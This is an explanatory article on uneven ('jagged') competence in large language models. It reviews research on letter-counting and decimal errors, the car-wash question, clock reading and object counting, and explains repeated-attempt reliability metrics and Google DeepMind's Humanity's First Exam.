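# Jagged capabilities in large language models: uneven competence, failures on easy tasks and error loops

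## What does it mean to call a language model jagged?

Large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from a huge amount of text how to continue whatever text they receive. The strongest models now produce results that specialists had missed for decades, but they still give wrong answers to some questions that most people find easy. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness.

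Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is an example of both. In 1957 the Swiss mathematician Hugo Hadwiger conjectured that eight smaller copies of a convex solid (one without hollows or dents, such as an egg or a cube) are always enough to cover the original. By 2023 mathematicians had lowered the proven number to 14. In late 2026 an experimental system built on Gemini 4 Carbon found a proof for eight, using about six pages of elementary geometry, according to Infobae's *Gemini 4 Carbon de Google resolvió un problema matemático de 70 años* (2026). Researchers at Google and the University of Illinois checked the argument and wrote it up. Inc. Russia reports that they intervened very little in the search and that their paper has not yet been peer reviewed. A second program based on the same model rewrote the proof in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every logical step.

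In November 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test made up of elementary questions. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, and models from several companies get it wrong. The questions are grouped into families of four closely related ones, and a model earns credit for a family only if it answers every question correctly on all four attempts. Gemini 4 Carbon earned credit for 80.5% of the families, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). Few people who could solve a problem in convex geometry would have trouble with the sign, although the exam result and the proof are not quite comparable, since the exam tested the model alone, without web search or code, and the proof came from a larger system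 that included the model.

A language model is jagged if its abilities are uneven compared with the usual pattern of strengths and weaknesses in people. The jagged frontier is the irregular boundary between the tasks a model does well and the tasks that seem equally difficult but that it does badly. A model that handled easy questions and failed hard ones would be weak but not jagged.

### How developers build and use a model

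A model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that are often a word or part of a word. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, it learns to predict the next token. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes this using words instead of tokens. The model receives a passage with the last word missing and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, so that the actual next word becomes a little more probable. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 175 billion parameters. The training text comes from web pages, books, transcripts and whatever else the developer can obtain.

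Later training turns this text predictor into something useful. In one method, people compare answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Another method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), needs no human judge for each answer. The model attempts a task whose result a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or code that must pass certain tests, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct result. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described the simplest version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, in *Ilya Sutskever*. The model may take thousands of steps before it proposes a solution, and a grader's score for that solution becomes the training signal for every step. Sutskever also pointed out a difference from pre-training that matters a good deal for jaggedness.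 Pre-training takes in all the text there is, but somebody has to choose the tasks for reinforcement learning.

After training, a model's performance also depends on test-time reasoning and on its harness. Test-time reasoning is the working that many models write out before they answer. Users can often choose how much of it a model does, and more of it takes more computation at each use, so a test score applies to a model at a particular setting. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its input and carries out its actions. A model that miscounts the letters in a word may count them correctly if its harness lets it write and run a short program. Kelly and colleagues deliberately left harnesses out of their exam so that the results would reflect the model itself.

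### Four kinds of unevenness

People apply the word "jagged" to at least four things, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The most familiar kind of jaggedness is unevenness across different tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models and three people on 85 simple visual puzzles, such as counting the regions in a picture. The people averaged 96.1%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved nine puzzles, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved three, although it is strong at reasoning and coding. Both companies have since released newer models. The six models also tended to solve different puzzles, so models can all be jagged without sharing the same strengths and weaknesses.

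Performance can also be uneven across small variants of a single task. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to simple arithmetic word problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were slightly smaller than average. According to The Yale Review, several models then did far worse than on the original problems. Those models are now old, but Kelly and colleagues still test for this type of failure by changing a question's wording, objects or layout without changing its logic.

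A model's performance can also vary across repeated attempts at the same prompt. Kelly and colleagues sampled four answers to each candidate question from the models on a screening panel, and kept the question only if at least one answer was wrong. They could have inferred little about a model's next answer from a single correct one.

Lastly, a model can get stuck in an error loop, a run of turns in one conversation in which it repeats a mistake or alternates between mistakes without making progress. For example, when told that its code has a bug, it may fix the bug but introduce a second, then fix the second and bring back the first.

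These kinds of unevenness can have quite different causes. Gaps between tasks may come from the training data. The Indian Express notes that the internet records what people do in the digital world and holds comparatively little about the physical one. A failure on a variant of a question suggests that the model relied on a superficial pattern. It may, for example, use every number given, which works in most school problems. Repeated attempts differ because a model outputs probabilities for the next token, and the software usually picks the token partly at random. Two runs that differ at one token can end in different answers. In a long conversation, the model's earlier mistakes become part of the input for its next reply.

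One score can also combine several kinds of jaggedness. In Humanity's First Exam, a model can lose credit for a family whether it fails one variant every time or misses a single answer out of sixteen, though a developer would want to know which happened.

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) argues that "jagged" only describes a pattern until we know which intermediate quantities a task requires and whether the system computes them. We rarely know this for large systems, so the paper studies neural networks on an artificial task with a known hidden step, computing five sums from a board of records. On ordinary data, the networks' predictions were on average within 0.0003 bits of the correct ones, by a standard measure of distance between probabilities, well below the target of 0.01 bits. On cases constructed to probe them, the same networks were off by as much as 0.25 on a scale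 from 0 (identical probabilities) to 1 (no overlap). They had learned the hidden sums unevenly, which explained some of the failures but not all. The average on ordinary data had concealed both the failures and the uneven learning.

### Where the word comes from

The observation is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that high-level reasoning took computers relatively little computation, while low-level perception, which people find effortless, took a great deal. This became known as Moravec's paradox, and *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the precursor of the idea of jaggedness. The failures on visual puzzles fit the paradox well, but some others do not. GPT-3 did well on complex language tasks yet was unreliable at simple arithmetic, a weakness few people in 1988 would have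 predicted for a computer. Calling a model jagged therefore doesn't indicate where its weaknesses are, even roughly, as Moravec's paradox does.

The image of a jagged edge comes from a paper that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and seven co-authors posted in September 2023. In their experiment, AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. They described a "jagged technological frontier", with some tasks easily within AI's reach and others, seemingly about as difficult, outside it. They take the view of a worker, who needs to know whether the next task falls inside the frontier and can't reliably tell from how difficult it seems.

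On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI and former head of self-driving technology at Tesla, used "jagged intelligence" in a post to describe how leading models could solve complex maths problems yet struggle with very simple ones. His example was a model that had just given the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. The Indian Express credits him with coining the term, but O'Toole (2026) reports in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, that Mollick replied three minutes after the post with a link to the 2023 paper. Karpathy answered that he now doubted himself and might have come across the paper before. O'Toole thinks it probably inspired the phrase.

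The consultants' paper used "jagged" to describe a boundary between tasks, but Karpathy used it to describe a kind of mind. In people, he wrote, many abilities are "highly correlated and improve linearly all together, from birth to adulthood". "Linearly" is surely too neat. The Yale Review makes the more modest claim that one skill in people can often predict ability at similar skills. An employer can therefore learn something about a candidate's general competence from an exam result. The same result from a model supports much weaker conclusions, because the model may have the skill tested without the related skills a person would have.

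Economists have since taken up the idea. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI differs from people and older technologies, which are also imperfect, because its errors are "local" and "opaque". A small change in phrasing or formatting can turn a good answer into a bad one, and the user usually can't tell in advance when this will happen.

By the time Patel interviewed Sutskever, the word was common enough to head the first chapter of the published transcript. Sutskever found it hard to reconcile models' strong results on difficult tests with their seemingly small economic effect, and he gave the cycle of returning bugs as an example of something strange going on. He said he did not know the reason, but he suggested that the problem was more fundamental than a list of missing skills because models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they apply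 less of what they learn to cases unlike those in their training. A word for a pattern of results had thus become part of an argument about how models learn, and many researchers would not fully accept that argument.

### Uneven compared with whom?

Every version of the idea depends on a comparison with people. A task is "easy" because people find it easy, and two tasks are "similar in difficulty" because they seem so to us. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept", since a model seems jagged to the extent that its profile of strengths and weaknesses is unlike ours.

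People are uneven too, so Morris and colleagues take as their baseline the performance of a whole group of people, which has its own peaks and valleys. A model with the same peaks and valleys counts as smooth, whatever its overall level. A system that was worse than people at everything by the same margin would be perfectly smooth on this definition, as would one that was uniformly better, while a system that matched people on average could be very jagged. Morris and colleagues build a numerical index from this definition. A pocket calculator is about as uneven as a machine can be, but this doesn't surprise people because they don't expect it to write a letter. A chatbot writes fluently and calls itself "I", so we are inclined to assume that its other strengths and weaknesses are also like a person's.

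The definition leaves open some choices that can change the result. Morris and colleagues allow the baseline to be either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts, and a model's coding ability might look like a peak compared with the adults but a valley compared with the experts. They also compare models and people without tools, which they admit is a simplification because in practice both will have calculators and search engines.

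Researchers can also make the comparison unfair by how they run it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows from cognitive science the distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, the use of that capacity on one occasion. A child may fail a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs because she misunderstood the question, and a model may fail because of the prompt's format or a restriction on its output. Experimenters often give human participants instructions and practice trials, then test models with neither. Observers can just as easily make the opposite error and credit a model with a human capacity it lacks because its answer is fluent. A single pass or failure therefore doesn't establish whether a model has the capacity being tested.

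Humanity's First Exam shows how much calling a model jagged depends on the human scores used for comparison. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters had to answer each original question correctly for it to stay in the exam, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models tested, answered 97.8% of the exam's questions correctly on a single attempt. On that measure the model did better than the people, though the raters' figure comes from checking the original questions and may not cover the variants. Astra answered every question correctly in 92.4% of the families, but raters who miss about one question in eleven would also make mistakes in some families. The exam's designers had also picked questions that at least one model on their panel got wrong, and among those they kept the ones where a leading model's failure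 would look absurd to a person.

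## Which easy questions do models get wrong, and why?

Kelly and colleagues began Humanity's First Exam by collecting posts from X and Reddit in which newly released models made elementary mistakes. The famous mistakes have several causes. Some happen because the text reaches the model in a form that hides the letters or digits it needs, and others because a prominent detail, such as a short distance, suggests the wrong answer. Pictures cause many of the rest, and accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam.

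### Letters and digits

"Strawberry" has three r's, but until recently language models confidently gave the wrong number, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) recalls. The usual explanation starts with tokens. A program called a tokeniser replaces each token with an identifying number before the model processes it. Most tokenisers learn their tokens by byte-pair encoding, a method that starts with single characters and repeatedly joins whichever neighbouring pair is most frequent in a sample of text. Common strings of letters therefore become single tokens. One tokeniser might split the word like this:

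str | aw | berry

The model then receives three numbers, which don't show that "str" contains one r and "berry" contains two. To answer correctly, the model must have learned how each token is spelled, count the r's in each, and add them up. Models do learn a good deal of spelling in training. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which models that read tokens could still recover the correct spelling of words.

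Tokenisation alone does not seem to explain why models miscount the letters in a word. Uzan and Pinter tested seven models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 175,000 strings of four to ten characters. Accuracy at counting a letter had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in the string (−0.05 on average, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). It correlated more strongly with the string's length (−0.21) and most strongly with the true count (−0.31). Models made more mistakes when there was more to count, which looks like an ordinary difficulty with counting.

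Tokens mattered more for questions about a letter's position. The seven models counted letters correctly 77% of the time on average, but found the position of a letter's first occurrence only 44% of the time and of its last occurrence 32% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy on these position questions depended most on the length of the token containing the letter, which suggests that a long token obscures the order of the letters inside it. But all seven models read tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how well a model would count if it read single letters.

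A model that gives the wrong count may still contain the correct one internally. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained a probe, a simple separate classifier, to predict the count from a model's internal activity, and found the information in the early and middle layers. They also used activation patching, which means copying part of a model's internal state from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measuring how the output changes. They found that a few components in the last layers made the correct number less probable.

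Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often work out the answer and then suppress it. That may be right, but these models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and the Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" most of the time whatever the word. The models also had to give the count as the next token, without writing anything first.

Spelling a word out letter by letter helps with this task because it gives the model roughly one token per letter, but it isn't always enough. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) includes a model's reasoning as it counts the r's in the misspelt word "strawberrry". The model listed the letters, found r's in positions 3, 8, 9 and 10, and correctly concluded that there were four. It then rechecked the end of the word, counted three, and returned to four. At one point it spelled the ordinary word "strawberry"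 correctly but wrote that it had two r's.

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the leading models answered the original strawberry question correctly but could still fail when it was changed slightly. Adding an extra r to the word and a distracting remark in brackets made Gemini fail, and made-up words also caused errors. The paper presents screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the original question. If so, a correct answer to it is now weak evidence that a model can count letters. The paper reports only a handful of failures, found by trial and error, so they don't show how often current models make such mistakes.

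Decimals seem to raise a similar problem. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) explains the claim that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9 by how a tokeniser often splits the two numbers:

9 | . | 11

9 | . | 9

On this account, the model compares the last tokens of 9.11 and 9.9 and picks 9.11 because 11 is more than 9. That would be correct for software versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.9, but as a decimal 9.9 is larger because it has 9 tenths and 9.11 has only 1. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which writing out the steps didn't help a small Qwen model, because the steps contained the same faulty rule. Comparing 9.11 with 9.8, it wrote that the whole numbers were equal, and then that .11 must be greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8.

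But the tokens can't be the whole explanation. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) used several prompt layouts to ask Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether 9.8 or 9.11 was bigger. The model was wrong every time when the prompt was laid out as a question and answer, but right every time in a plainer layout with the same numbers. It also compared 8.7 with 8.12 correctly in both layouts, which is hard to explain if it simply compares 7 with 12.

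Sandoval then looked for the part of the model responsible for the error. Each layer has an attention stage, which moves information between tokens and consists of many parallel units called heads. When he copied the output of the attention stage at layer 10 (of 32) from the plain layout into the failing one, the model answered correctly in all 1,000 trials. Copying in the other direction produced the error. Any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads were enough to fix the error, while the odd-numbered heads did not fix it.

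This is a striking result, but I wouldn't build much on it, as a lawyer might say of a single witness.

The study covers one small model from 2024 and, in effect, one pair of numbers. Of the five pairs Sandoval tried, three caused no error in either layout, and the repair failed on a fourth, 10.9 against 10.11. He also ran the model with the randomness switched off, so 1,000 trials of one prompt add little information beyond the first few. Sandoval starts from a proposal by Levy and Geva (2025) that models represent a number as a string of digits instead of as a quantity. His experiment is compatible with this but doesn't establish it, and neither work shows how the leading models of late 2026 compare decimals.

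### A car wash 50 metres away

In February 2026, a question about a car wash spread across social media. The user wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

Opper, a company that sells access to many models through a single service, asked 53 models the question later that month. Each had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 42 chose walking on a single run, usually on the grounds that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. When Opper ran every model ten more times, five were right every time, 33 were never right, and 15 varied.

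The models' reasons did not always support their choices. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on the first run, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food causes pollution. In the next ten runs it made the same argument but chose walking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic car wash might require the car, but still recommended walking.

Researchers call this kind of shortcut a surface heuristic because it bases the answer on a superficial feature of the question instead of what the question requires. Walking is sensible advice in most questions about a nearby destination. *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of brainteasers, includes a category in which an unstated physical requirement makes the obvious answer wrong, and models averaged 40% on it. The paper argues that the models have the knowledge that a car must be at the car wash but fail to use it. *Would You Walk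 to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls the error salience bias, meaning that the stated number outweighs the unstated requirement. One answer it reproduces described the question as "trickier than it sounds" but still recommended walking.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tried to measure how much each part of the question matters. They used seven models whose developers have released the parameters, which allowed the researchers to read off the exact probability of each answer. Their score is

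score = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

so a positive score favours walking. A score of 2.2 means that the model gives "walk" about nine times the probability of "drive". Six of the seven models favoured walking on all six wordings of the car-wash question, with average scores from 2.2 to 13.8.

The researchers then replaced either the distance or the goal of getting the car clean, and measured how much the score changed. When the replacement contradicted the original wording, changing the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much effect as changing the goal. R&D World and others reported these ratios from the first version of the paper, but they depend heavily on the replacement text. With neutral replacements, the ratios ranged from only 1.2 to 19, and the revised paper concludes only that distance matters more than the goal, by an amount this method can't determine precisely.

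A second experiment avoids the problem by leaving the wording alone and changing only the distance, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Li and colleagues compared the car wash with a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, its car-wash score would favour driving and stay about the same at every distance. None of the seven models had a flat score like this. Their car-wash scores fell with distance in much the same way as their coffee-shop scores, and the relationship was roughly

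car-wash score = coffee-shop score + a constant

where the constant lay between −2.0 and −10.1, depending on the model. The goal of washing the car therefore made driving more probable, but did not rule out walking. The six models that failed switched to driving only once the car wash was between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away.

The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, chose driving on every wording of the car-wash question and favoured it at every distance, although its score still fell as the distance grew. It was right mainly because it had little preference for walking to begin with. Its coffee-shop score was only 0.9 at 10 metres, and the car-wash goal lowered its scores by about 2.5, giving roughly −1.6, which means "drive".

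### Is the question unfair?

According to R&D World, IBM Think argued that the episode reveals as much about the ambiguity of people's intentions as about reasoning. The objection has some force, because someone who asks whether to walk implies that walking is a real option, and a cooperative listener might assume that the car is already at the car wash. Many people also get the question wrong. When Opper had the polling company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the question with the same two options, only 71.5% chose driving. GPT-5 did about as well, with seven correct answers out of ten. A wrong answer to this question is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons differently from a person.

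Telling the model where the car is prevents only some of the wrong answers. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the question 20 times under each of several conditions. The model never chose driving when given the question alone. Adding details about the car, including its location and parking status, raised the success rate to only 30%. Asking the model to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering raised it to 85%. If the model had failed only because it was unsure where the car was, the added details should have helped more.

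Li and colleagues provide a better test than one viral question. They built 100 pairs of everyday scenarios in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. In one pair, the edit changes "couch" to "lamp", because a lamp is light enough to carry. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a scenario only if at least four agreed on the better action. They excluded scenarios in which both actions were acceptable. They then tested ten models on the scenarios in July 2026.

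The pairs also expose a flaw in the car-wash test. A model that always recommends driving answers the car-wash question correctly without considering the car, but it will also recommend driving to the car wash to buy a gift card. The table shows how often some of the models chose the more demanding action, such as driving, when the requirement applied and when it didn't.

| | Requirement applies (should be high) | Requirement removed (should be low) |
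|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score in the first column, but it applied the missing requirement in nearly a fifth of the edited scenarios. DeepSeek V4 Pro distinguished between the versions about as well as the raters did. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the same ratings determined which scenarios stayed in the test.

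The ten models still had difficulty with scenarios like the car wash, in which an object has to be at the destination. On average, they chose correctly 73% of the time in these, compared with 92% or more in every other type. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, they recommended driving only 46% of the time. People had agreed on the answers, so ambiguity doesn't explain the errors well. Several of the ten models have newer successors, which may do better.

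Paired scenarios also give reason to doubt that simple prompts fix the problem. Jo's prompt made one model choose driving more often, but Jo didn't test whether the model would still choose walking when that was right. Li and colleagues tried three similar prompts on four models, asking them to think step by step, list necessary conditions or break down the goal. Only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model made a model reliably better at telling the two versions apart, by about four percentage points.

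To find where the reasoning goes wrong, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained probes on the models' internal states to detect whether the hidden requirement applied. The probes were right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B. They then took the internal state from a prompt that stated the requirement explicitly and patched it into a run on the original question. This multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 600 in Qwen3-14B but had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B, even though the probe indicated that the information was there.

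Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that models have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it when deciding. The patching results fit that conclusion for GPT-OSS-20B, but the probe results call for some caution. The scenarios came from an earlier benchmark, and Li and colleagues report in *The Model Says Walk* that the two versions of a scenario in that benchmark differed in length by ten words on average. If the same was true here, a probe could have detected the difference in wording instead of the requirement. The researchers also varied the reasoning allowance for four models from 256 to 16,384 tokens, which barely changed the pattern of errors.

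### Kiwis and other irrelevant details

In Apple's older kiwi problem, by contrast, the added detail should have no effect. As The Yale Review quotes it, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Subtracting the five small kiwis gives 185, which is wrong because they still count toward the total.

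*Numeracy in Large Language Models* reports that irrelevant additions of this kind lowered performance by up to 65% in some models. In school exercises, a phrase like "but 5 of them" often introduces a subtraction. The paper also reports that changing only the numbers in a problem reduced accuracy, which suggests that the models had partly memorised how to solve familiar problems.

Apple's researchers adapted their questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of primary-school word problems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that judged 42% of the GSM8K questions invalid, which makes the absolute scores hard to interpret. Invalid questions matter less for the drop in scores between the original and altered problems, since the two versions share most of their wording.

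Some evidence suggests that more recent models are harder to distract. When Li and colleagues added an irrelevant clause to their 100 scenarios, such as a remark that the couch had a light grey cover, the ten models' choices shifted by at most 2.3 percentage points. But a grey cover doesn't suggest either driving or walking. The kiwi remark is a harder test because it contains a number and seems to call for a calculation, so a model could ignore the cover and still subtract the kiwis.

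### Clocks

Models also do poorly at reading clocks with hands. R&D World reports that on ClockBench, a test that uses pictures of analogue clocks, the best model in the 2026 AI Index was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Halfbuilt (2026), a less established source, identifies that model as GPT-5.4 and reports that a Claude model scored 8.9%.

Reading an analogue clock involves more steps than most adults notice. *Lost in Time* (2025) lists the abilities it requires, including judging spatial relationships, holding intermediate results in memory and sustaining attention. A reader has to find the centre of the dial, tell the hands apart, judge their angles and convert the angles into a time. The minute hand moves 6 degrees a minute and the hour hand moves 30 degrees an hour. At 2:30, the hour hand is at 75 degrees, halfway between the 2 and the 3, and the minute hand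 is at 180. Someone who mixed up the hands would read that clock as about 6:12.

Some mistakes in these steps change the answer much more than others. Misjudging the minute hand by 30 degrees changes the answer by five minutes, while the same mistake with the hour hand changes it by an hour. When ClockBench first appeared, the median error was three minutes for people and one hour for the best model, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. The weakest models were off by about three hours, which is what random guessing would give on a 12-hour dial. A one-hour median is consistent with misreading the hour hand or confusing the two hands, but the median alone isn't enough to tell which.

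Raw accuracy can mislead here too. Of the test's 180 clocks, 37 showed impossible times, and a model could earn credit by recognising them. Grok 4 labelled 63.3% of all clocks invalid, and got many of its correct answers this way rather than by reading the time.

One explanation for the failures is that training data probably contains too few pictures of clocks showing different times, as Fu, González and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*. They examined GPT-4.1 and whether further training could solve the problem. They found that models were improving, but that the skill still generalised only to a limited extent when the clocks looked different. A model may have learned what certain clocks look like at certain times without learning how the angles of the hands determine the time.

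Another possible cause is the way images are converted for the model. Many systems divide an image into small patches and turn each one into a list of numbers, which the language model processes alongside the text. This conversion may preserve the fact that a picture shows a clock but lose the exact angle of a thin hand. If the angle is lost, the model can't recover it by reasoning in words, whereas a model that knows how to spell "strawberry" can write out the letters and count them.

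Scores on an undated copy of ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* leaderboard are consistent with this. Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL scored 14.4% in the version designed for extended reasoning and 39.4% in the version without it. GPT-5 scored 11.1% at its high reasoning setting, and the chat version scored 32.8%. The versions differ in other ways, so reasoning may not have caused the lower scores, but it didn't solve the problem.

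Models have improved quickly at reading clocks. The best score at ClockBench's launch was 13.3%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Decoder, and the 50.1% in the AI Index is nearly four times as high. Newer models have come out since, so the 50.1% is probably a poor guide to late 2026. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (November 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, alongside a specialised clock-reading program, to check whether computer-generated clocks were readable. Using the models as checkers implies some confidence in them but doesn't measure how well they read clocks.

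### Counting objects

One question in Humanity's First Exam shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four. A model can get the total wrong by missing a mug, counting one twice, or misjudging whether one is at the front or has steam rising from it.

One mug may extend over several of the patches described above, and one patch may contain parts of two mugs, so the model has to work out which parts belong together before it can count anything. Overlapping shapes should make this harder, because the boundary between two objects then runs through a single patch. This explanation of the errors is plausible, but Kelly and colleagues didn't test it directly. They did find that extra test-time reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols, as one would expect if many of the errors occur before the model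 starts to reason in words.

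## How often does a model fail at something it can do?

A model that miscounts the steaming mugs may lack the skill and keep failing, or it may have the skill but use it inconsistently and count them correctly on the next attempt. A missing skill needs more training or a tool, whereas an inconsistent model may do better if the user asks several times and compares the answers. Scores from one attempt per question can't distinguish these cases, because a model that always fails on the same 3% of questions gets the same average score as one with a 3% chance of failing on every question.

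### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Researchers separate the cases by running each task several times. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of tasks a model solves in one attempt. The share it solves at least once in k attempts is pass@k, and the share it solves in every one of k attempts is pass^k. If a model has probability p of solving a task each time, and its attempts are independent, then for that task

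pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

and the score on a whole test is the average over its tasks. Extra attempts can only raise pass@k and lower pass^k. A programmer who can check every attempt automatically may care most about pass@k, because one working program is enough. A shop that lets a model answer its customers cares more about pass^k, because each customer sees only one answer.

Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 97%. Model A has a 3% chance of failing on each prompt, while model B always fails on the same 3% of prompts and never fails on the rest.

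| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on one attempt | 97% | 97% |
| Right at least once in four | over 99.99% | 97% |
| Right on all four | 88.5% | 97% |
| Right on all sixteen | 61.4% | 97% |
| Right by majority vote of three | 99.7% | 97% |

Repeating the tasks doesn't lower model B's score, because it fails the same ones every time. Most real models fall between A and B. The average of p^k over many tasks can't be lower than the average p raised to the power k, so any model with a pass@1 of 97% has a pass^4 between 88.5% and 97%. A score near the bottom of that range means the errors are spread evenly across the tasks, and a score near the top means a few tasks cause most of them.

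*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the share of tasks a model solves on all k attempts. The benchmark tests customer-service agents, which are models that act through software tools. The agent has to follow a company's rules and change the company's records correctly while a second language model plays the customer. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on one attempt but only about 25% on all eight attempts. If it had been equally likely to fail every task, it would have solved only about 2% on all eight, so it must have handled some tasks dependably and others erratically.

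Testers can't observe p directly, so they estimate pass^k from a limited number of attempts. They calculate the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain only correct answers. For example, there are 15 ways to select four attempts from six. If a model answers a prompt correctly in five of six attempts, five of those 15 selections contain no mistake, so its estimated pass^4 on that prompt is one third.

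### When a majority vote helps

The simplest remedy for inconsistency is to ask three times and take the answer that appears at least twice. The chance that this answer is right is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term covers three correct answers and the second covers exactly two. For model A, this gives 0.913 + 0.085, or about 99.7%, so voting removes more than 90% of its errors. Model B gives three wrong answers to each prompt it can't solve, so the majority answer is still wrong.

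Between these extremes, the result depends on whether the model is right more than half the time. Voting raises a 60% chance of success to only about 65%, and lowers a 40% chance to about 35%. (This assumes that the wrong answers agree with one another. If they differ, the right answer can be the most common one even when it appears less than half the time.)

In Opper's car-wash test, 33 of the 53 models never chose driving, the correct answer, in ten runs. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs would almost certainly not have changed their answer. GPT-5 chose driving in seven of its ten runs. If that is its true rate, a majority vote over three runs would be right about 78% of the time, which is better than a single run but still not dependable.

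Voting also triples the computation. It works only when software can tell whether two answers match, which is easy for numbers and multiple-choice answers but difficult for essays. Voting comes too late if an agent has already acted on its first attempt, for example by sending a customer a refund.

A developer could instead remove the randomness by having the software always pick the most probable next token. Repeated attempts would then mostly agree, but they could all be wrong. A small change in wording could still change the answer, so a test of consistency needs reworded versions of each question as well as repeated attempts at it.

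### How Humanity's First Exam works

Google DeepMind's exam uses both. An earlier paper on the same problem, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), had found that leading models could solve graduate-level problems but failed on some elementary ones. Its aim was to apply to language models the standards that engineers use for online services. Engineers rate a service by the number of nines in the percentage of time it is available, so five nines means 99.999%.

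Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary tests hide failures on easy tasks because they report pass@1 or pass@k on increasingly specialised problems. The researchers know of no earlier test that used elementary tasks with text and pictures to measure consistency across both repeated attempts and variants of a task. Google launched their test on Kaggle, a data-science competition website, on 24 November 2026.

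The researchers first assembled a pilot set of 500 prompts from social media, public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams. Prompts in broad categories such as visual perception often tested several skills at once, which made failures hard to interpret. The researchers therefore divided the material into 23 narrower abilities and wrote new questions, called seeds, that each tested only one.

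Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if it was easy to explain, was solvable without expertise, and produced an error on the screening panel, and if failing it would look absurd. The panel's five models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This process produced 321 seeds in May and June 2026.

The finished exam has 136 families, each with a seed and three variants, or 544 prompts in total. The prompts cover 20 of the 23 abilities, including arithmetic, basic physics and following formatting instructions. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), 316 prompts include a picture and 228 contain only text. Google published 112 prompts and kept the other 432 private so developers couldn't train models on them.

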